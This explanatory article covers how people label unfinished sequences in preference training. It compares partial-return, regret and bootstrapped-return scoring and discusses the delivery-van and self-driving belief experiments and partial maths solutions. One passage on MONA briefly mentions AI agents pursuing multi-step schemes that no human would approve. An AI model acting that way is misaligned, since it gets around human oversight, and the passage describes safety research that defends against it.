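# How people judge unfinished reasoning, and how preference training reads their judgements

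## Preference labels on unfinished sequences

Preference training is a family of machine-learning methods in which people compare pairs of outputs from a system, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards the outputs they chose. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reached a wide public through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one component of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, tune it to human preferences, and train it further on tasks where a program can check the answer, which include much of mathematics and coding. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that such programs seldom exist for safety-critical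 decisions, customer service and teaching, so developers still depend on human judgement in those areas.

In RLHF for language models, people usually compare whole responses. But sometimes they compare parts of a sequence, such as two-second clips of a simulated robot walking or the opening lines of two attempts at an algebra problem. These labels are harder to interpret because the labeler may have been thinking about what would come next.

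### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) uses numerical rewards to learn how to act. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action receives a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards.

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a segment is any continuous piece of it. A prefix is a segment that starts at the beginning and stops before the end. A segment's continuation is whatever follows it. The table defines the remaining terms, with notation close to that of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022).

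| Term | Notation | Driving a car | Writing a solution step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | Position and speed | The question and the steps so far |
| Action | $a_t$ | Steering, braking | The next step |
| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | How the driver tends to react | The language model |
| Reward | $r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | A penalty on hitting something | 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
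| Return | $\sum_t r_t$ | The total for the drive | 1 or 0 |
| Value | $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} r_t \mid s_0 = s\right]$ | The total expected from here on | The chance of finishing correctly |
| Advantage | $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ | Braking now, against the driver's average | How far a step shifts that chance |

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over outcomes when actions follow policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. Advantages under an optimal policy are never above zero, because no action can improve on the best one. Many formulas include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Distant rewards count in full when $\gamma = 1$, and only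 the immediate reward counts when $\gamma = 0$.

Researchers can choose how much text counts as one "action" in a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action. The state is the text so far, and the transition is deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same setup, with a discount factor of 1 and a reward only when the text ends. Kim and colleagues use larger units, with a question $q$ followed by reasoning steps $o_1, \dots, o_T$. The first few steps form the context that someone judges.

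When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, Gao and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the probability that a continuation sampled from the policy reaches a correct answer. Suppose a model has written three steps of a solution and would finish correctly in six out of ten attempts from there. The value of the prefix is 0.6. A fourth step that raises the success rate to nine in ten has an advantage of 0.3, and an arithmetic slip that lowers it to one in ten has an advantage of −0.5. These figures depend on the model. The same three steps would have a higher value under a stronger model that was better at catching its own slips.

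Reward therefore records what has happened, while value is a forecast that depends on who carries on.

### From a choice to a training signal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularised the procedure that most later work follows. They trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the true reward. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, declared a tie, or said they could not tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise that reward. Contractors then compared clips of the new behaviour. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

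The step from answers to reward function needs a formula for how likely a person is to choose one segment over another. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Give each segment $\sigma$ a score $S(\sigma)$. The probability that a person prefers the first segment is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2))}}$$

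The predicted probability that a person prefers one sequence to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people still make some mistakes when one sequence is clearly better.

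Training then consists in finding scores that make the recorded answers likely. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right]$$

The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the first segment scores three points higher and the person chose it, the loss is about 0.05. If they chose the second, the loss is about 3.05, and the optimiser will move the two scores closer together or reverse their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

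So far the score is an empty slot. The label records which segment a person chose and carries no trace of why, and the loss has no definite value until someone decides what $S(\sigma)$ is. Knox and colleagues make this point in their 2022 paper, where they call the loss "under-specified" until the preference probability has a formula. Christiano and colleagues filled the slot with the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

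$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in \sigma} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward function under construction. Nearly all the work that Knox and colleagues surveyed did the same, including the work behind the early versions of ChatGPT. Other choices are possible. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare the partial return with a score for how good the decisions were (the negative of regret) and with the bootstrapped return, which adds an estimate of the reward still to come. The labels and the loss can stay exactly as they are while the function that comes out of training changes its meaning.

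### The car and the wall

An example from Knox and colleagues (2022) shows how much the choice of score matters. It has two short segments of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and drives towards the wall, and the segment stops just before the impact. In the second, the car starts on the verge of a crash and escapes with a scrape.

The first segment has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a small penalty and the crash has not happened yet. If the penalty for the scrape is one point, the logistic formula predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the car that is about to hit the wall. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will tend to prefer the other car.

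That is an untested guess about readers, though it is hard to disagree with. A person who chooses the scraped car is making a prospective judgement, because they judge the segment partly by how they expect it to continue. An engineer who fits the partial-return formula to that choice is applying a myopic reading, which treats the label as if it depended only on rewards inside the segment.

The two cars in the example differ in both where they start and where they end up, so a person might choose the second because it ends in safety or because its driver did well in a bad position. Both reasons depend on more than the rewards in the segment, but they imply different scores.

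People object to a car speeding towards a wall because they expect it to hit the wall. A defender of the partial return could instead assume that they dislike the sight itself, and give it its own penalty. This would fit the label, but the reward function would then treat the approach as bad in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an everyday version. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys them more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If the reason is her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook vegetables more often, when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

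The mismatch is starker in step-by-step reasoning. If the only reward comes with the final answer, every unfinished solution has a partial return of zero. Under the true reward, the partial-return formula then predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two prefixes, even if one contains an obvious blunder. Anyone who understands the problem would prefer the other one. Kim and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a segment on the way to a good outcome has earned nothing so far. People still prefer it if they imagine a favourable continuation, but the preference may reverse if they imagine a bad one. Kim and colleagues support this account with general psychological research on how people simulate future outcomes and compare them with alternatives, not with measurements of how people read partial solutions.

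What a person imagines also depends on what they believe. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid quickly. Path A takes one step to the left edge, and path B takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step carries a penalty, so path A has the higher partial return. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will still prefer B. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot leaves on the left and reappears on the right, will prefer A. They give opposite labels even though both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

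The problem largely disappears once a sequence is complete. Knox and colleagues (2022) show that scoring by regret gives the same probabilities as scoring by partial return when two segments start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and run to the end. Two finished answers to the same question meet those conditions if the task ends with the answer, but in a conversation it does not. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) stress that systems such as ChatGPT hold dialogues of many turns, so a complete reply can still be an early part of an unfinished exchange.

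Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They also told the Atari contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors who follow these instructions produce exactly the labels that the partial-return formula assumes. Whether people can follow the instructions is an empirical question, and the formula can't be used to detect when they don't.

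### Two senses of "myopic"

The word "myopic" has a second use in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. A myopic reading is a way for engineers to interpret labels, whereas a myopic optimiser is a training algorithm that chooses each action for its immediate reward alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Engineers can read labels myopically without using a myopic optimiser, and they can use a myopic optimiser without reading labels myopically.

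Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately combine a myopic optimiser with a far-sighted judge. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. A MONA agent picks the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All the deliberate foresight comes from the overseer. The aim is to remove the incentive for schemes that take several steps to pay off and that no human would have approved. Prospective judgement is useful in this design, and the training objective has an explicit place for it.

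The 2017 experiments had the opposite combination. Christiano and colleagues interpreted labels using only the rewards inside each clip, but trained the policy with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995, which give weight to rewards far ahead. Language-model training can ignore later rewards both when interpreting labels and when optimising the policy. Knox and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that developers of dialogue systems assumed the partial-return model and also treated each reply as a separate task, ignoring later turns. These systems may still plan across tokens within a reply, because the reward arrives only with the last token.

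An annotator forms a judgement and reports it as a label. A preference model relates that label to a score, fitting the score produces a learned reward, and reinforcement learning uses the learned reward to train a policy. The preference model introduces the myopic reading. By then the judgement has been reduced to a single choice, and the later algorithms cannot recover what the annotator had in mind. In much work on mathematical reasoning, a program replaces the annotator and labels each step by sampling completions and checking their answers, often to train a process reward model (a model that scores individual steps). These labels take later steps into account by construction, but they are evidence about the program's continuations, not about what people expect.

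## Evidence that people look past the segment they are shown

The best evidence that people consider what might come after a segment when they judge it comes from two experiments, neither of which involved written reasoning. In one, people compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. In the other, they compared videos of a simulated self-driving car.

### An early hint

Christiano and colleagues suggested that human feedback could train an agent better than the true reward because it "might provide a better-shaped reward", and they reported that it did so on some tasks. A well-shaped reward gives credit for progress as well as success. In a game that gives points only for hitting a target, a well-shaped reward would also give some credit for lining up the shot, so the agent would learn sooner how to hit the target.

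If contractors preferred clips in which the agent was about to score, the resulting reward function would credit the agent for rewards that they anticipated but had not yet seen.

This is weak evidence of foresight. The explanation was a conjecture, and a neural network can learn a well-shaped reward from labels that reflect no foresight. The partial-return formula constrains only the total reward of a clip, so the network can spread the reward for a hit over the moments before it.

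Pairs of clips in which nothing is scored would give a cleaner test. They were fairly common in the Atari games with sparse rewards. Christiano and colleagues compared the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward and rated these pairs as ties. A contractor who consistently picked one of the clips must have been judging something other than the score.

### The delivery task

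Knox and colleagues ran a more direct test for their 2022 paper. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The van moves one cell at a time, with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50, and the episode ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the episode ends |
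| A move on white road | −1 |
| A move on brick | −2 |
| A coin in the cell | +1 on top of the road cost |
| A roadblock in the cell | −1 on top of the road cost |

The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and told subjects to maximise the van's profit. Subjects practised on small maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove two episodes on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. For each pair, they could choose either segment, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

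Most preference studies can't check what a person was responding to because nobody knows the person's reward function. In this study, the researchers had taught people the reward function, so they could calculate the partial return of each segment and the value of each state under optimal driving.

Suppose a van is six moves from its destination on plain white road. The first five moves towards it cost 1 dollar each and the sixth earns 50, so the van's current state is worth 45 dollars. Three moves towards the destination cost 3 dollars and leave the van in a state worth 48. Three moves away also cost 3 dollars but leave it in a state worth 42. The two segments have the same partial return, so the partial-return formula predicts an even split between them. But driving away loses 6 dollars of expected profit, which is that segment's regret, while the segment towards the destination has a regret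 of zero.

Knox and colleagues paired every possible three-move segment with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled pairs that differed by various amounts in partial return and in state value, and deliberately included many for which partial return favours one segment and regret favours the other.

When they fitted the partial-return formula to the first batch of answers, the resulting policies did worse than a van moving at random, so they later collected a second batch to improve the fit. The new pairs included segments that ended after different numbers of moves, which provided information about the cost of a move. The results below use both batches.

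The researchers excluded 93 of the 143 subjects: 58 scored too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

This filter may have favoured people who plan ahead. Two of the seven questions asked whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or enter the brick area, and the correct answer to both was "Yes, in certain circumstances". Accepting a small penalty now for a better route later is the kind of thinking the study was meant to detect. The effect is probably small, since someone could get both questions wrong and still pass. The sheep rule is less of a concern, because hitting a sheep both lowers a segment's partial return and raises its regret.

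### Holding partial return constant

If people cared only about partial return, the values of a segment's start and end states would not affect their preferences once partial return was accounted for. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs of segments with the same gap in partial return. The answers varied enough for the test at two gaps, one dollar and two dollars.

In both sets, people tended to prefer the segment with the better change in state value. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two quantities rise together, was at least 0.3, with a p-value below 0.0001. A correlation of 0.3 is moderate. If the calculation treats every answer as independent, the p-value is somewhat too low, because each subject gave dozens of answers. Even so, a correlation of this size in both sets is hard to explain if people only added up the rewards inside the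 segment.

Knox and colleagues then compared how well each formula predicted all 1,812 answers. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which fits a formula on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing. For partial return and regret, they fitted only a scaling factor, so that the choice of dollars as the unit would not worsen either formula's predictions.

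| Formula | Mean loss | Equivalent probability for the recorded answer | Reduction in loss from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% | 0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% | 11% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% | 17% |
| Weighted formula (described below) | 0.548 | 58% | 21% |

The probabilities in the third column are $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a formula gave to the recorded answers. The gain from regret is small for any one answer, moving the typical prediction from 54% to 56%. Relative to chance, though, regret improves the loss by about two thirds more than partial return does. Over 1,812 answers, the advantage adds up to about 85 units of log-likelihood, far more than luck would normally produce, even allowing for the repeated answers from each subject.

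No formula could have brought the loss to zero, because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of them, and people make mistakes and disagree with one another. Knox and colleagues also oversampled pairs on which the formulas disagree, so a random selection might have shown a smaller gap.

They also tried Christiano and colleagues' idea that people sometimes answer at random. They fitted the rate of random answers to the data, and none of the losses improved, even in the third decimal place.

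### What people seemed to weigh

The weighted formula splits regret into three parts: the value of the state where the segment starts, the rewards inside the segment, and the value of the state where it ends. The weight on each part is fitted to the data. The table below gives the fitted weights, scaled so that the rewards inside the segment have a weight of 1, next to the weights that each simpler formula implies.

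| Formula | Start value | Rewards inside | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the subjects' answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Subjects gave the end value almost the same weight as the money they could see the van gain or lose. This is the most direct sign that they looked past what they were shown, because the end value depends entirely on what could happen after the segment stops.

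The start value measures how good the van's opportunities were at the start. Regret counts it in full, so a van in a good position has more to lose by driving badly. Subjects gave it only about half the weight that regret does. That puts them roughly midway between regret and Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which has no term for the starting state. The comparison with the bootstrapped return is inexact because Marklund and Van Roy use the person's own estimate of the end value, while the fit used the value under optimal driving.

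A better fit to the answers also matters for training, though how much depends on the data. Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the subjects' answers and calculated the best policy for each. In this task, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but regret did so more often with between about 18 and 90. Here, regret's practical benefit was therefore mostly that it needed fewer labels, as long as they included the second batch of pairs.

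### What the delivery task leaves open

The subjects had learned the exact reward for every event and had practised driving on the same map, so they knew what a good outcome was and could see how to reach it. An annotator who compares two clips of a walking robot usually gets only a sentence or two of instructions. The experiment shows that people look ahead when they know what they are looking for, but annotators with a vaguer goal may look ahead less, or less accurately.

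However, Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best move would be hard to work out from most cells. Subjects' own estimates must often have differed from the optimal values used in the analysis. This mismatch makes the regret formula's fit more impressive and may explain part of the remaining error.

Another limitation is that the task was deterministic. In such a task, regret equals the loss in expected return over the segment, but the two differ when luck is involved. Suppose a driver can take a safe road worth nothing, or a gamble with even odds of winning 8 dollars or losing 10. The gamble loses a dollar on average, so taking it is a mistake. A driver who takes it and wins has still made a mistake, but ends up 8 dollars better off than expected.

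People who judge decisions would prefer the driver on the safe road, and people who judge outcomes and prospects would prefer the lucky gambler, but both would give the same answers about the delivery van. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which way they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines that possibility.

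The correlation also has a simpler explanation. State value in the delivery task mostly reflects how close the van is to its destination, so subjects could have preferred vans that moved closer without imagining how the segment would continue. As with the car and the wall, an extra reward for the approach itself would explain many of the same answers.

### Changing what people expect

A correlation can't show whether people look past the segment, because segments with better prospects also look different. The van faces another way or ends up elsewhere on the map, and any of these differences might explain the choice. An experimenter can instead show everyone the same segments and change only what they expect to happen next. If the answers change, something outside the segments must have caused it.

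Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, used videos of a self-driving car from the CARLA simulator. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another first watched it start in the same situation but drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no introductory video.

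Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, all showing legal driving. The two cars in each pair followed the same route for the same length of time. One drove faster, in a way that could be dangerous if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, for example, one car stays behind a slow vehicle, while the other overtakes it and gets further across a bridge. Overtaking saves time if the car drives well, but it is risky to encourage in a car that swerves.

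Participants marked how strongly they preferred one video over another, how confident they were, and why. The researchers kept only those who strongly preferred, with extreme confidence, normal driving to both hitting a guardrail and running a red light. That left 146 of the 259 participants, and the researchers dropped eight more at random so that each group had 46.

The videos changed what participants thought of the car. The two video groups wrote comments on its driving afterwards, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the comments from 1 to 10. Comments from people who had seen the crashes received lower ratings.

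The crash video also moved preferences towards cautious driving, compared with the video of good driving. The difference had a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call a small effect. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will have the more cautious average about two times in three, counting ties as half.

| Comparison | p-value after correction for three comparisons |
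|---|---|
| Crash video against good-driving video | 0.015 |
| Crash video against no video | 0.229 |
| Good-driving video against no video | 0.847 |

Only the difference between the two video groups was statistically significant. Based on the p-values, the crash video may have contributed more to this difference, but the study was too small to show that either video changed preferences relative to seeing no video.

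This result is hard to explain with the partial-return formula. Whatever reward function people have, the partial return of a clip doesn't depend on an earlier video of the car, so all three groups should have given similar answers. The result is equally hard to explain with regret as Knox and colleagues define it, because optimal driving is the same however well this particular car drives. Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose a formula based on how the labeler expects the agent to drive.

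### How far to trust the driving result

The main alternative explanation is that the crash video changed what people wanted rather than what they expected. Someone who has just watched several collisions may care more about safety for the next ten minutes, whoever is driving. The lower ratings of the written comments show that opinions of the car had changed, but not that those opinions caused the cautious answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group that watches a video of a different car crashing. If that group became just as cautious, expectations about the car in the survey would not explain the caution.

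The instructions also encouraged people to look ahead. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that the survey was meant to improve a self-driving car, and worded the instructions so that people would treat their answers as lessons for the car rather than ratings of the clips. The two video groups also had to think about which skills the car still needed to learn. This is almost the opposite of Christiano and colleagues' instruction to consider only events in the clip. Dandekar and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that people can use their expectations than that they do so unprompted.

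Some of the statistical choices also weaken the result. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the researchers then removed some participants and analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. A video of crashes could easily make people more confident that overtaking is a bad idea. The analysis would then include more answers favouring caution from that group, even if nobody had changed their mind about which clip was better. Analysing all the answers, with confidence as a separate outcome, would deal with this.

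Still, the shift was in the direction that prospective judgement predicts. The progress-bar explanation of the delivery task can't account for it, because the overtaking car gets equally far across the bridge in every group's version of the clip. Together, the two experiments make it likely that people's expectations affect their labels, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary annotation work.

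### The psychology that researchers cite

To support their account of prospective judgement, Kim and colleagues cite work on mental simulation from 1982, a 1986 article by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, and a 2016 review by Ruth Byrne. These works are well known in psychology, but they concern rather different tasks.

In an essay in the 1982 work, Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "simulation heuristic", the tendency to judge events by how easily we can imagine them. In one of their stories, two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone who read the story thought the second man would be more upset. Both men had missed their flights, but it is easier to imagine the second man catching his.

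In their article on "norm theory", Kahneman and Miller argued that an event brings to mind the alternatives we compare it with, and that it seems surprising or upsetting when those alternatives are very different from what happened. In one example, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. People expected the driver who almost never picked up hitchhikers to feel more regret than the one who often did, presumably because it is easier to imagine the driver who rarely stopped driving past. Byrne reviews later research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened.

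In these examples, people read a short story with a known ending and said how someone would feel about it, whereas an annotator has to choose between two sequences whose endings are unknown. The research is good evidence that people compare what happened with what might have happened, the comparison that underlies regret. It is weaker evidence that they forecast how an unfinished sequence will end and then judge it by the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky discussed simulation as a way of making predictions, but the airport story doesn't test that use.

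### Unfinished written reasoning

A limited literature search found no published experiment that asks people to compare prefixes of written reasoning and measures, or changes, what they expect to come next, though one may exist. Kim and colleagues don't provide this evidence, because their training pairs came from language models and from checks of whether final answers were correct. In one experiment they cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse, on the grounds that people judge incomplete reasoning less favourably. The experiment doesn't test that claim, which may well be true, because the labels came from a rule.

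The driving results may not carry over to text. A person can see at a glance whether a van is heading for its destination, but may have to solve an algebra problem to see where three lines of working are heading. Many annotators won't have the time or skill to do that, and may just check whether the latest line follows from the one before. Their labels would then reflect whether the step is correct, which is different from both its reward and its value, since a correct step may not help solve the problem.

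Dandekar and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. One group of annotators could see the model solve similar problems and another could see it fail, before both groups compare the same pairs of unfinished solutions. In some pairs, one solution would follow an ambitious approach that only a strong model could finish, and the other would follow a slow but reliable one. If annotators consider how a solution is likely to continue, those who saw the model succeed should choose the ambitious approach more often.

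## Formulas for scoring an unfinished sequence

If people judge a segment partly by what they expect to follow it, a preference model needs a term for the continuation. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which differ mainly in whether they assume no continuation, an optimal policy's continuation, or the one the annotator expects. Apart from the delivery and driving experiments, most of what researchers know about these formulas comes from proofs, small examples and simulated labels.

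### Four scores

A segment passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, with an action $a_t$ and a reward $r_t$ at each step. An asterisk marks values under an optimal policy, and $V^b$ is the annotator's belief about how much reward will follow a state. The annotator is more likely to prefer the segment with the higher score.

| Score | Formula | Continuation assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$ | None |
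| Negative regret | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\right]$ | An optimal policy's |
| Change in expected return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$ | An optimal policy's |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^b(s_T)$ | The one the annotator believes in |

The partial return counts only the rewards within the segment. Marklund and Van Roy point out that it equals the bootstrapped return of someone who assigns a value of zero to every end state. Such a person would have to believe that nothing good or bad can happen after the segment ends.

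Regret adds up how much each action loses compared with the best action available at the time. A segment without mistakes has zero regret, and every mistake raises it. The change in expected return is the reward earned so far plus the best that could still follow, minus the best that could have followed from the start. Both formulas require people to know what an optimal policy would do, or at least to recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise are less likely to do so.

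The bootstrapped return drops that requirement, since $V^b$ can be badly wrong. It also has no term for the starting state, so a driver gets no credit for starting in a bad position. Knox and colleagues tried a version with optimal values in place of $V^b$, which differs by one term from both the partial return and the change in expected return. When they learned reward functions from the delivery answers, regret did as well as this version or better.

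### When the formulas agree

With deterministic transitions, the value of an action is the reward it earns plus the value of the state it leads to, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the formula for negative regret gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

The sum adds the value of each intermediate state once and subtracts it once, so only the first and last values remain. Negative regret therefore equals the change in expected return. For the delivery van that drove three moves away from its destination, the right-hand side is −3 + 42 − 45 = −6, which is the negative of its regret of 6.

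In a comparison, anything that both segments' scores share also cancels out.

| Condition | Formulas that make the same predictions |
|---|---|
| Deterministic transitions | Regret and change in expected return |
| Both segments start in the same state | Change in expected return and bootstrapped return, if the annotator expects optimal behaviour |
| Both segments end in the same state | Partial return and bootstrapped return |
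| Both segments run to the end of the task | Partial return and bootstrapped return |
| Deterministic transitions, same start, and both run to the end | All four |

Comparing segments that end in the same state is useful because the annotator's forecast of what happens next does not affect the comparison, even if it is wrong. The same is true of segments that run to the end of the task, provided the annotator realises that the task is over.

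### A lucky result from a bad decision

When transitions involve chance, regret and the change in expected return separate. Knox and colleagues isolate the part of each step that comes from luck:

$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = A^*(s_t,a_t) + \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The left side is one step's contribution to the change in expected return. The first term on the right is the quality of the decision. The term in brackets, which regret leaves out, is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected from that decision.

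The driver who gambled at even odds to win 8 dollars or lose 10 reduced the expected return by 1 dollar by deciding to gamble. Luck then adds 9 dollars after a win or subtracts 9 after a loss, so the total change in expected return is 8 or −10. The regret is 1 in both cases.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* has a similar example with the delivery van. A van that enters a tunnel on the map comes out of another tunnel chosen at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that comes out of a good exit can have a larger change in expected return than a carefully driven one, even though the careful van has less regret.

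Whether people judge outcomes or decisions affects what a system can learn from their labels. Knox and colleagues compare two versions of a gamble against a safe option worth nothing. The player loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins 9 in the first version or 11 in the second, so gambling is a mistake in the first and the right choice in the second. People who always choose the better outcome rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both versions. Their labels are identical, so no algorithm could learn from them whether to gamble. People who judge decisions prefer the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

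That argument applies to people who never choose at random. If people's choices are partly random, an algorithm could estimate the size of the prize from how often they prefer the win to the safe option, but the estimate would depend on their mistakes following the logistic formula rather closely.

Chance plays little part when a language model writes a solution by itself, because the transitions are deterministic. It matters more when the next step depends on a user's reply or the result of a web search. A badly chosen search could find the right page by luck, and annotators would then have to decide whether to reward the choice of search or its result.

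### Two prefixes of a solution

Suppose annotators see two attempts at the same mathematics problem, and only a correct final answer earns the 1 point of reward. Prefix P is a tidy calculation with no errors, but it doesn't help solve the problem. Prefix Q proposes a substitution that would simplify the problem, but it doesn't include any calculation yet. Both have a partial return of zero because neither has reached a final answer.

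A strong solver reaches the right answer with probability 0.2 when continuing from P and 0.8 when continuing from Q. A weak solver reaches it with probability 0.3 from P but only 0.1 from Q, because it can't complete the substitution. The choice probability is the logistic function of 5 times the difference between a solver's two values.

| Who continues | Value of P | Value of Q | Difference times 5 | Probability of preferring Q |
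|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (partial return) | – | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| The strong solver | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.95 |
| The weak solver | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| An unrestricted optimal solver | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 | about 0.50 |

The factor of 5 sets how consistently people choose the better option. A factor like this is needed because values here run only from 0 to 1. Without one, the formula would predict that people choose a certain success over a certain failure only 73% of the time. Knox and colleagues fitted such a factor to the delivery answers.

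The strong solver does slightly worse than the weak one from P, perhaps because it persists with the calculation while the weak solver gives up and guesses. The example doesn't depend on this difference. If both solvers had a 0.3 chance from P, the strong solver's figure in the last column would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92.

An annotator who pictures the strong solver will nearly always choose Q, and one who pictures the weak solver will usually choose P, even if they agree about every line of the mathematics and about what counts as success. Someone who sees only their labels might conclude that one of them misunderstands the problem, or that they want different things.

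For two prefixes of the same question, the choice between regret, change in expected return and bootstrapped return makes no difference, and the only open issue is whose values to use. When transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel for any policy, so the advantages of a prefix's steps add up to its reward plus its end value minus its start value. If the strong solver succeeds 60% of the time from the bare question, P scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and Q scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The gap is 0.6, as before.

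Using the optimal policy, the obvious candidate from theory, removes the preference altogether in this case. A solver with no limits can read P, write that the calculation isn't making progress, and start again with a better method. Its chance of success is close to 1 from either prefix, so both have almost no regret.

The same reasoning applies to most mistakes in a written solution. An arithmetic slip adds no regret if the optimal solver would notice and correct it. Only irreversible damage adds regret, such as handing in a wrong final answer or using up the space for working. The delivery task was different because every wasted move cost money. In reasoning tasks that reward only the answer, regret against an optimal solver is therefore nearly useless for describing what people prefer, since people clearly object to blunders.

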